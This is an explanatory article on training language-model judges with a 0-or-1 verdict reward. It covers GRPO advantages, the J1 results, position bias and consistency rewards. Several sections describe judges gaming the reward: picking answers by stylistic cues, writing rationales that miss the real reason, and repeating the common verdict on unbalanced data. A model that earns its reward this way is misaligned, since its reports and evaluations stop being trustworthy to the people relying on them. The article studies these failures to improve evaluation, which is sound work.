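# Training judgement models with a 0-or-1 correctness reward, and what happens when only the verdict is rewarded

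## How a 0-or-1 verdict reward trains a judgement model

A judgement model, or judge, is a language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. It receives a question and one or more answers, writes out its reasons (the rationale), and ends with a decision (the verdict), such as "answer A is better" or "this proof is wrong". Since 2025, developers have mostly trained judges by reinforcement learning. The judge produces many outputs, each output receives a number called a reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 if the verdict matches a known label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the rationale.

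Rewarding only the verdict saves work because nobody has to grade the rationales, but the rationales may not stay sound as the verdicts improve.

### What judges are for

Researchers first used strong language models as judges to evaluate work that has no answer key, such as essays or advice, because human graders are slow. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), judges now assess dialogue, summaries and creative writing, as well as the intermediate steps of mathematical and logical arguments.

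Developers also use a judge's verdicts or scores as the reward for training a second model, the policy model. Many papers call a judge used this way a generative reward model. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a judge built at Meta, describes judging as part of every stage of development, from the training signal to the final benchmark. A bad verdict makes a reported result wrong if it occurs in a benchmark, but in training it shapes the behaviour of another model.

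The most ambitious use is oversight of work that people cannot easily check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) argue that training on human feedback only works if people can tell good output from bad, which they often can't for a large program or an obscure factual claim. They proposed training a model to point out flaws, on the assumption that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. In their experiments, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see the model's criticisms. This use depends on the rationale, because a verdict of "flawed" alone doesn't give a human overseer a specific flaw to confirm.

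A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A pointwise judge reads a single answer and gives it a score, say from 0 to 10. Pairwise judging is the most common way to collect preference data, but *RealMath-Eval* (2026) says that rubric-based grading and feedback to students need an absolute score. A critic is a judge that reads one answer and writes feedback to help a person or a model correct it.

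Saunders and colleagues trained the same models both to say whether an answer contained a flaw and to describe the flaw. They found no clear trend of the ability to describe flaws catching up with yes-or-no detection as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. So a gap between verdict and rationale existed before anyone rewarded judges for verdicts alone. A verdict reward trains detection directly and can affect how well a model describes flaws only indirectly.

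### Training before 2025

The older approach was to train a model to score answers without giving reasons. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, both from 2022, added a scoring layer to a language model and fitted it to pairs of answers that people had compared, so that the preferred answer got the higher score. Researchers then began prompting GPT-4 to compare answers and explain its judgements. To avoid depending on a closed model, others fine-tuned small open models to imitate written judgements. PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's annotations, JudgeLM on GPT-4's, and *Prometheus* (2023) on feedback that followed thousands of custom scoring rubrics. PandaLM and JudgeLM did not reason towards a verdict, since they generated the decision first and the explanation afterwards, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge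 for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that such fine-tuned judges had become classifiers overfitted to their own training format and biased towards surface quality.

Verdict rewards avoided several of these difficulties. They need only a label for each pair, which is far easier to obtain than a good written critique. They also let the judge learn its own way of reaching a verdict instead of copying a teacher's prose. The same approach had just worked very well in mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 learned to solve problems from a reward for correct final answers. In October 2025, *OpenReward* (2025) cited a growing number of judges trained this way, including JudgeLRM and J1. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant approach.

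### The reward and the advantage

Write v for the judge's verdict and v* for the label. The verdict reward is

R = 1 if v = v*, and R = 0 otherwise.

Some systems add a small reward for correct formatting. A pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately, can learn from the same pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues give theirs a reward of 1 if the answer labelled as better gets the higher score.

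A reward is only a number, and a training algorithm has to turn it into changes in the model. Most judges use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect on each input. GRPO drops that second model and compares the judge's outputs with one another. For each input the judge writes a group of complete outputs, called rollouts, each with its own rationale and verdict. Every rollout i gets its reward r_i, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

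A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout did than the other rollouts for the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To keep the process stable, the algorithm caps how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

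### Eight rollouts

For example, a judge model might compare two answers that explain how to calculate compound interest. Answer B uses the formula for simple interest, so the label is A. The judge writes eight rollouts, choosing A in five and B in three. It mentions the wrong formula in only two of the five rollouts where it chooses A. In the other three, it prefers A for its clearer headings.

The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.625 × 0.375, which is 0.484. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29.

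| Rollouts | Reason in the rationale | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B uses the wrong formula | A | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 | A has clearer headings | A | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 | various | B | 0 | −1.29 |

The reward reinforces a rollout that cites the headings, a stylistic reason, exactly as strongly as one that cites the formula, the decisive reason. Three rollouts cited the headings and only two cited the formula, so the combined effect is to reinforce talk of headings more.

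When the reward arrives only at the end of an output, DeepSeekMath gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose one of the three wrong rollouts noticed the faulty formula, then decided that B's friendly tone outweighed it. The sentence that names the fault still gets −1.29, like the rest of the rollout. The algorithm can't reward or penalise a remark separately from the verdict. DeepSeekMath also describes a version with a separate reward for each reasoning step, but that requires a way to grade the steps, which a verdict reward is meant to avoid.

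Whether training on the eight rollouts favours judging by headings or checking the formula depends on the reasons given in the three wrong rollouts, which the example has not yet specified. If all three also judged by presentation, that approach was right in three of six rollouts, and its average advantage is −0.26, well below the +0.77 for checking the formula. If all three instead tried to check the formula and made mistakes, checking averages −0.47 and judging by headings averages +0.77. In both cases, the reward separates good reasons from bad ones only by how often each kind ends in a wrong verdict.

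If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is 0. The mean reward is 1 if all eight verdicts are correct and 0 if all eight are wrong, and in both cases no reward differs from the mean. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) treats these groups as wasted computation, and developers often screen them out in advance. For *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight judgements per pair before reinforcement learning and kept only pairs that the judge got right between two and six times.

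The waste is a smaller problem than the bad habits that can go uncorrected. A judge might learn, for example, to pick the answer with clearer headings. If that habit gives the right verdict all eight times on some pair, the judge learns nothing further from the pair, so training on it does nothing to correct the habit.

### Guessing

A pairwise judge can also be right by luck, since a random guess between two options is right half the time. Suppose a judge finds the decisive flaw in 40% of pairs, always gives the right verdict when it does, and flips a coin otherwise. Its label accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 70%. This figure doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from verdicts based on the flaw. The guesses contribute 30 of the 70 points, so the judge's spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the real reason, is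 30/70, or about 43%.

If a model answers mathematics questions that each have a thousand possible answers, and it again solves 40% and guesses at the rest, guessing adds 0.06 of a percentage point to its accuracy. About one in 670 of its correct answers is a guess. In general, if a model solves a fraction p of the questions properly and guesses among k equally likely options on the rest, its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/k, where the second term comes from lucky guesses.

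| Task, with 40% solved properly | Possible answers | Accuracy | Guesses among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise verdict | 2 | 70% | 43% |
| Pairwise verdict with ties allowed | 3 | 60% | 33% |
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 21 | 42.9% | 6.7% |
| Mathematics question with a thousand answers | 1,000 | 40.06% | 0.15% |

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their case against verdict-only training on this contrast. They report that even strong judges give flawed critiques with 20 to 30% of their correct verdicts. They observe that people who train models on mathematics have the same problem with true-or-false questions, and deal with it by deleting them or rewriting them as fill-in-the-blank questions. A pairwise comparison can't be rewritten this way, because choosing between two answers is the task.

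Guessing can also earn the reward in mathematics, but less often. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, found that 24% of a standard set of about 7,400 mathematics problems had a whole number between −10 and 10 as the answer. A random guess from that range is correct 4.76% of the time (third row of the table). Among the correct answers to these problems, proper solutions still outnumber guesses fourteen to one.

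They also point out that GRPO magnifies the effect of luck. In a group with n₊ correct and n₋ wrong rollouts, each correct one gets an advantage of √(n₋/n₊). A lone correct verdict among eight therefore gets +2.65, while if seven of the eight are correct, each gets only +0.38. This suits mathematics, where a rare success probably reflects a rare good idea, but a judge's lone correct verdict may just as easily be a lucky guess.

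Inputs that are too hard also do more harm in judgement training than in mathematics training. When a mathematics problem is beyond the model, all eight rollouts usually fail, so the advantages are zero and the problem has no effect on the model. When a pair of answers is beyond the judge and each verdict is an independent coin flip, all eight verdicts agree in only 1 of 128 groups on average, so nearly every group produces an update that is pure noise. Screening doesn't help much, because a filter that keeps pairs with two to six correct verdicts out of eight would keep 93% of the pairs on which the judge is guessing at random.

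The arithmetic shows that label accuracy alone is weaker evidence about a judge than about a model that solves equations, although real judges are rarely as evenly random as this.

### What the reward favours

Verdict rewards do not, on average, teach judges to guess. A correct guess from the 40% judge gets an advantage of about +0.65, while a wrong guess gets −1.53. The two are equally common, so the average advantage of a guess is negative.

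Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove the general result. Their subject is mathematics, but the proof uses nothing except probabilities, so it carries over to verdicts. Let α be the chance that a rollout with sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, β the same chance for a rollout with unsound reasoning, p the share of rollouts that are sound, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group the average advantages are

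- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is larger than β, the first is positive and the second negative, and training makes sound reasoning more common. Wen and colleagues assume α > β, on the grounds that models learn a good deal of ordinary logic before reinforcement learning begins. For the 40% judge, α is 1, β is 0.5 and σ is 0.458. Sound rollouts average +0.65 and guesses average −0.44, a difference of 1.09. The guesses add noise that slows training, but training still favors sound reasoning on average.

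How strongly the reward favours sound reasoning depends on α − β, and a coin flip is about the weakest alternative to sound reasoning. A superficial cue can be much more accurate. If the longer, better-formatted answer carries the better label in 90% of training pairs, and a judge that reads carefully is right 95% of the time, the difference in average advantage shrinks from 1.09 to 0.18 with the same 40% share of careful rollouts. If the cue is also right 95% of the time, the difference is zero. If the annotators who supplied the labels favoured long answers, the cue can match the labels more often than careful reading does, and the reward then works against sound judgement.

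A verdict reward reinforces reasoning only to the extent that it makes the verdict more accurate, so sound and unsound reasoning earn the same reward if they lead to equally accurate verdicts.

The argument holds whether or not the judge writes its reasons before its verdict, because a model can in effect settle on an answer while reading the question and then write text that leads up to it. Chen and colleagues describe this in judges that write rubrics, where length or formatting predicts the label and the judge makes up plausible criteria to fit. A correctness-only reward also gives no direct credit for checking that takes effort. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that evaluates software agents and can probe the state of a computer before deciding whether a task is done, and points out that a right verdict gets the same reward with or without the probe.

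When α equals β, the verdict reward on average pushes the rationale neither toward good reasons nor away from them. What happens to the rationale then depends on chance in the sampling, any extra reward for format or length, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which tends to keep the rationale where it began. A judge that starts out with good reasons may keep them for a long time because nothing pushes it to change them.

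### Two predictions

If the argument is right, reasoning should survive verdict-only training wherever the verdict depends on it. A judge can't tell from the headings alone whether a long calculation contains a slip, so a rollout that skips the work will be wrong more often. Where a simple cue predicts the correct verdict as well as reasoning does, the reasoning may decay without any drop in label accuracy. Hong and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that on objective tasks such as mathematics and coding, the decisive criterion is clear, and verdict rewards work well by sharpening how the judge applies it. On subjective tasks, such as deciding which reply in a chat is more helpful, the verdict can depend on which criteria the judge picks and how it weighs them, and a single number at the end gives little guidance about those choices.

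Both predictions have some support from outside checks of the reasoning. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after mathematics training that rewarded only the answer, and counted a success only when both the reasoning and the answer were correct. Another language model checked the reasoning, with manual spot checks. The trained model did better at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024, so reasoning survived and even improved on problems with little room for shortcuts.

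In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle tasks with a reward for the final answer. To measure whether the model used its written reasoning, they cut the text short at successive points and forced an answer. If the answer hardly changed, the model was making little use of the text. They also tested whether a second model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. During training, the model's use of its reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the second model's ability to recover the answer fell on 17.

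Then they trained the model again on the same tasks with no written reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, this made almost no difference, with the reasoning model finishing about 5 points behind the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, the reasoning model finished 18 points ahead. So the model kept using its reasoning where that helped, and elsewhere stopped using it or never began to. The model also tended to use its reasoning at the end of training on the same tasks where it had used it at the start, as one would expect if the reward doesn't push the text in either direction.

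Yu and colleagues deliberately preferred tasks with many possible answers to tasks with two, so lucky guessing is unlikely to explain what they saw. A judge chooses between only two verdicts, so it has the problem of lucky guessing in addition to the one they saw.

Even in logic, a model rewarded for its answers can get more of them right while its reasoning remains flawed. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), an answer-based reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of hard deduction problems from 46.0% to 91.31%, but its reasoning often contained invalid steps. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in a judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), where verdict-only training made the verdicts more accurate but the judgements leading up to them worse.

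## J1: a judge trained on verdict correctness

J1 is the best-documented case for rewarding a judge on its verdict alone. Whitehouse and colleagues trained language models with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters using GRPO, with five rollouts per input. No human labelled the training pairs or graded the rationales, yet every J1 model scored higher on average than its starting model. At 70 billion parameters, the team removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to encourage exploration.

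### Pairs with a known winner

A verdict reward needs pairs of answers in which the better one is already known. These pairs are easy to make in mathematics. J1 takes its recipe from an earlier Meta paper, *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which used a model called Mixtral to solve each problem several times, then paired a solution that reached the right final answer with one that didn't.

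Chat prompts have no answer key, so J1 uses a method from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024). Mixtral answers the user's prompt, then writes a "noisy" version of the prompt that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" and answers that too. A good answer to the altered prompt should be a bad answer to the original, so J1 uses it as the worse answer of the pair.

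One of J1's training pairs starts from a puzzle about a bag, a table and a box in a line. The table is right of the bag and left of the box, and the bag is right of the box. The task is to decide whether this is possible. It isn't, and the better answer gives that verdict. The worse answer responds to a noisy version of the puzzle, in which the box is left of the table and the bag is left of the box. That arrangement is possible (bag, box, table), and the worse answer explains why clearly and correctly, but it doesn't answer the original puzzle.

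J1's training set has about 22,000 pairs of answers: 17,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems. In the chat pairs, the same model wrote both answers and both were meant to be good, so polish shouldn't reveal much about which one is labelled better. Under those conditions, a reward for correct verdicts favours careful reading over stylistic cues.

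A judge can reach the right verdict on these pairs without solving the problem. The worse answer to the bag puzzle begins by restating the altered conditions, so a judge can reject it by comparing them with the question. That is a valid reason to reject an answer, but it gives the judge practice in spotting answers to the wrong question, and most bad answers in real use address the right one.

The labels are also partly assumptions. Nobody checked that Mixtral's ordinary answers were good, and Wang, Kulikov and colleagues say only that the other answer is likely to be worse. In the mathematics pairs, a faulty solution counts as the better answer if it reaches the right number.

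It may also matter that Mixtral wrote all the answers J1 was trained on. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), Meta's follow-up to J1, trained judges for use as reward models and found that a judge trained on answers from the policy model itself worked better than one trained on answers from elsewhere.

### Gains over the untrained models

| Benchmark | Pairs | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
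|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (human preferences and checkable answers) | 22,900 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 69.6 |
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 3,000 | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors, varied style) | 4,000 | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench (hard questions, answers by GPT-4o) | 350 | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval (detailed instructions) | 205 | 30.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
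| Average | | 48.3 | 61.9 | 64.3 | 75.0 |

JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% on them, compared with 50% on the other three benchmarks. The untrained 8B model scored barely above chance on JudgeBench. The trained model scored 42.0%, which is clearly better than chance, but it still failed on most pairs.

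The RM-Bench result is the most encouraging for the method, because RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and isn't swayed by differences in style. J1's score rose by 19 points at 8B and 13 at 70B, which we wouldn't expect if the verdict reward had mainly taught it to prefer well-presented answers. The noisy-prompt pairs probably contributed to the gain, since attending to style did little to help the judge reach the correct verdict on them.

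Gains were smaller for Qwen3-32B, which already reasoned at length before answering. Training it on both pairwise and pointwise judging raised its average score from 77.3 to 80.8. It gained 10.3 points on PPE Correctness, the 12,700 PPE pairs with checkable answers, but only 0.6 points on JudgeBench. J1 also had a higher average score than EvalPlanner, which learned from the same pairs by an older method, at both 8B and 70B.

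A model can reach most of J1's performance by training on the same pairs without written reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an older kind of scoring model, which gives no reasons, from the same 8B starting model on those pairs. It averaged 66.6 across the five benchmarks, against 69.2 for J1 in that comparison, so the reasoning added 2.6 points.

### Penalties and format rewards

The team also tried penalising wrong verdicts and paying extra for correct formatting. These are the results for the 8B judge:

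| Reward | Average | PPE | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts only | 61.8 | 59.8 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| With a penalty for wrong verdicts | 60.4 | 59.6 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 |
| With a format reward added | 61.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the plain reward works best and that the additions slightly hurt performance. The average scores support this, although the penalty raised the JudgeBench score and the format reward raised the FollowBenchEval score.

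In theory, the penalty should have changed nothing, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Unless the penalty treated unreadable outputs differently from wrong verdicts, the penalty run was a repeat of the plain run, and the differences between them are due to chance. Those differences are 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval and 2.9 on JudgeBench, both small benchmarks. The format reward changed those two scores by less, so the safest reading is that neither the penalty nor the format reward helped.

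### Position bias and the consistency reward

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The untrained 8B model got 67.4% of JudgeBench pairs right in one order and 42.3% with the answers swapped. To counter this, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of every pair into the same training batch. They also tested a consistency reward, which is 1 if the judge gives the correct verdict in both orders and 0 otherwise.

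| 8B judge on PPE Correctness | Right in the original order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Trained on both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Trained with the consistency reward | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference here, though on JudgeBench it raised the share of pairs right in both orders from 36.6% to 42.0%. The consistency reward made the verdict much less likely to flip when the order changed. Accuracy in a single order fell slightly, so the judge gave no more correct verdicts than before, but more of them were on the same pairs in both orders. By subtraction, the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders also rose, from about 24% to 27%.

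On JudgeBench, the consistency reward raised the both-orders score from 42.0% to 45.4%, a change not much larger than the random variation between training runs. Accuracy still differed by 12 points between the two orders, but it was now higher in the other order. The 8B scores in the main results come from the judge trained on both orders with the plain reward.

The consistency reward makes a guess less likely to be rewarded. Without it, a judge that finds the decisive flaw in 40% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest gets 43% of its rewarded verdicts by guessing. With it, a guess must be correct in both orders, which happens only a quarter of the time if the two coin flips are independent. The judge is then rewarded on 40 + 60 × ¼ = 55% of pairs, and guesses account for 15 of those 55, or 27%. The gap in average advantage between finding the flaw and guessing widens from 1.09 to 1.51.

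A judge that relies on a stylistic cue, such as clearer headings, reaches the correct verdict in both orders whenever the cue points to the right answer, because swapping two answers doesn't change their headings. Suppose the judge finds the flaw in 40 of 100 pairs. In the other 60 it picks the answer with clearer headings, and that answer is correct in 54 of them. Then 54 of its 94 rewarded verdicts, or 57%, rest on headings, with or without the consistency reward.

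Neither version of the reward can correct a judge whose position bias is so strong that it always picks the first answer. Its rollouts are all right in one order and all wrong in the other, so every advantage is zero. Under the consistency reward, every rollout gets 0, so the advantages are again zero.

In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) get round this by sampling 16 rollouts in each order and adding together two advantages, one computed within the order and one across all 32 rollouts. Across all 32, a judge that always picks the first answer gets +1 for its correct verdicts and −1 for its wrong ones, so training can discourage the habit. The method raised the share of JudgeBench pairs that an existing 7B judge got right in both orders from 49.1% to 56.9%. Ordinary GRPO reached 52.0% when trained on data with equal numbers of A and B labels, and 51.7% when trained on both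 orders with twice the training time.

Xu and colleagues interpret flips as a sign of guessing. They found that judges, including those trained by reinforcement learning, flip more on harder questions. Some judges trained this way are extremely sensitive to order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that changing the order lowered the score of one judge, RRM-7B, from 75.8% to 29.6% on a set of instruction-following questions.

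A balanced average can hide position bias. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a judge that at first favoured the second answer and drifted towards an even split during reinforcement learning. Its preference still swung from batch to batch until the developers added a position correction to the advantage. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, measures how far the first-placed answer's share of wins is from one half. The figure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, but a low figure does not show that a judge is consistent, because one choosing at random would also score about 0.

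### Scoring one answer at a time

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so the order of answers can't bias it. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one on the same pairs of answers, without collecting any scores from people. The reward depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, so training doesn't give a score such as 7 out of 10 a fixed meaning. The judge learned to rank answers, and most of its scores were between 8 and 10.

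| Judge on PPE Correctness | Pairwise, original order | Pairwise, both orders | Pairwise flips | Pointwise accuracy | Pointwise ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 70B | 72.9% | 61.2% | 21.9% | 65.0% | 13.7% |
| J1 32B | 74.6% | 65.2% | 14.5% | 69.3% | 13.0% |
| J1 32B, trained on both tasks | 76.8% | 67.0% | 17.0% | 70.6% | 10.5% |

In the first two rows, separate models do the pairwise and pointwise judging. The single model in the last row does both and is more accurate than either specialized model.

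Whitehouse and colleagues point out that pointwise judging scores higher than pairwise judging when the pairwise judge must be right with the two responses shown in both orders. That comparison favors the pointwise judge, which has to get each pair right only once. Random guessing would pass the pairwise test a quarter of the time and the pointwise test nearly half the time. When the pairwise judge also gets one attempt per pair, it scores 5 to 8 points higher than the pointwise judge.

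Much of the pointwise judge's weakness comes from noise and ties, which averaging can remove. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the 70B pointwise judge from 65.0% to 74.8%, while a majority vote over 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judge only from 72.9% to 73.7%.

The flips also give a rough estimate of how many of the 70B pairwise judge's correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If its guesses are all based on position, it guesses on 21.9% of pairs and is right on half of those, so about 15% of its correct verdicts are lucky. If its guesses are random, only half of them show up as flips, and the share is about 30%. Neither estimate includes verdicts based on style, which don't flip.

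### The reasons J1 writes

Whitehouse and colleagues report that, in its rationales, J1 sets out criteria, writes its own reference answer, rechecks its first assessment and explains what is wrong with the weaker answer. One problem is to add up the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. J1 works out that each number appears in five subsets, so the total is 5 × 21 = 105, then checks both answers against this and finds the addition error in the wrong one.

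It's hard to know how much of this the judge learned from the reward. In the training prompt, the team told it to include criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer. They did not ask it to recheck its work, so that habit is more likely than the others to have been learned. Whitehouse and colleagues' ICLR 2026 conference poster shows a shorter prompt that doesn't ask for criteria or a reference answer, but they don't report which habits appear with that prompt.

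The J1 researchers also didn't grade whether the rationales were sound. Their benchmarks measure verdicts, and their account of the reasoning rests on selected examples. Those examples show why grading would matter. In one, two answers calculate the area of a right triangle with two equal sides and a hypotenuse of √52. The correct area is 13, and J1 rightly prefers the answer that gives it. The other answer multiplies the hypotenuse by one of the equal sides, as if that side were the height above the hypotenuse, and gets the multiplication wrong, arriving at 26.

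J1's reasoning mentions in passing that the side isn't the height, but identifies the multiplication as the "key error". Correcting only the multiplication would give 18.38, which is still wrong, yet the verdict would have earned the full reward.

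## Shortened reasoning, constant verdicts and overconfidence

Because J1's reward depends only on the verdict, a judge trained this way might learn to skip the reasoning, repeat whichever verdict is more common in its training data, or claim certainty every time. Several teams have seen judges start repeating one verdict, and they prevent it by balancing the data. The evidence on skipped reasoning and overconfidence comes mostly from models not trained as judges.

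### Answering without reasoning

A verdict reward discourages a model from skipping its reasoning only where the reasoning makes verdicts more accurate. Elsewhere, GRPO may even encourage skipping it, because the original version averages each rollout's update over its tokens. Each token in a correct 50-token rollout therefore gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct 500-token rollout. The averaging also reduces the per-token penalty on long wrong rollouts, so the net effect could be either shorter or longer reasoning.

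In J1, the 8B judges trained by Whitehouse and colleagues kept writing out their reasoning throughout training, as the prompt asked, without an extra reward for format. Most of the pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens of reasoning, or about 375 words. The pointwise judge usually wrote 300 to 400 tokens, which the researchers attributed to its having no second answer to compare. However, the length of the reasoning is a weak guide to how much the verdicts depend on it, since their scoring model, which writes no reasoning, did nearly as well.

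How much accuracy a judge loses by answering without reasoning depends on the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as pairwise judges, with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code, where a judge has to check steps. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the failures examined, the reasoning had introduced irrelevant considerations.

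*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether judges were consistent, which is weaker evidence because a judge can be consistently wrong. Most became less consistent when told to give only a verdict. On the harder questions, Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Some judges can't answer immediately. *SLMJury* (2026) gives judges a budget of either 10 or 8,192 tokens, and models that always think first use up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict.

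Accuracy isn't the only test, since many judges exist to train other models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, prompted two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, to check answers against a list of criteria. The judge wrote a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or a verdict alone. The team trained two small policy models on the verdicts, separately for medicine and science, and tested each trained model on two sets of questions. That gives 16 comparisons between any two formats. These are the results for critique-first judging against verdicts alone:

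| Questions | Policy better with critique first | Policy better with verdict only | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Science | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Reasoning before the verdict brought no overall benefit here. Giving the verdict first and then a critique worked best in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a faulty critique that then leads it to the wrong verdict. That might explain why critique-first judging did worse, but not why adding a critique after the verdict worked better than giving none. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique written after the verdict can't have influenced it. That improvement must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

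A judge that writes no reasoning can be a good source of rewards, even in mathematics. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) describe one that their company, FuturixAI, built from a 27-billion-parameter model. It reads a solution once and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They used that probability as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy model, whose accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards added only 0.65 points. The judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy model, and may have been able to solve most of these problems without written reasoning. When the training set contained only problems that the policy model mostly failed, the judge's rewards gave 74.1% and the answer key gave 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

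None of these judges were trained with a verdict reward, so the comparisons show when skipping the reasoning would lose little accuracy, but not whether training leads a judge to skip it. In J1, the most likely safeguards against skipping are a prompt that asks for reasons and training pairs that often can't be judged at a glance.

### Repeating the common verdict

A judge that marks single answers right or wrong can earn a good reward without reading them. If 80% of the training answers are correct, a judge that always replies "correct" earns an average reward of 0.8. The table compares that judge with two hypothetical judges that do read the answers.

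| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average reward, 80% of answers right | Average reward, 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "correct" | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 95% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Even-handed | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On the unbalanced data, the even-handed judge receives the lowest reward, though it catches far more errors than the others. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. An overall accuracy of 80% could describe a useful judge or, if 80% of the answers are right, one that accepts everything.

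Leniency is also sensible if the only goal is to maximise the judge's accuracy. With four right answers for every wrong one, the judge should return "wrong" only when the evidence of an error outweighs odds of 4 to 1.

GRPO can reinforce this preference until the verdict reward can no longer undo it. When a judge can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones, four in five groups of rollouts push it towards "correct", and one in five pushes it equally hard the other way. Once every rollout says "correct", every advantage is zero.

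Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, used a verdict reward to train a judge that examines one step of a mathematical solution at a time. To label a step, they had the policy model finish the solution several times from that point. Under their simplest rule, a step counted as correct if any of these attempts reached the right answer. With one small policy model, 70.2% of the steps were labelled "correct". In early experiments, such unbalanced data could lead the judge to say "correct" in most cases, so they discarded surplus "correct" examples until the two labels were equally common. They call this balancing essential for stable training.

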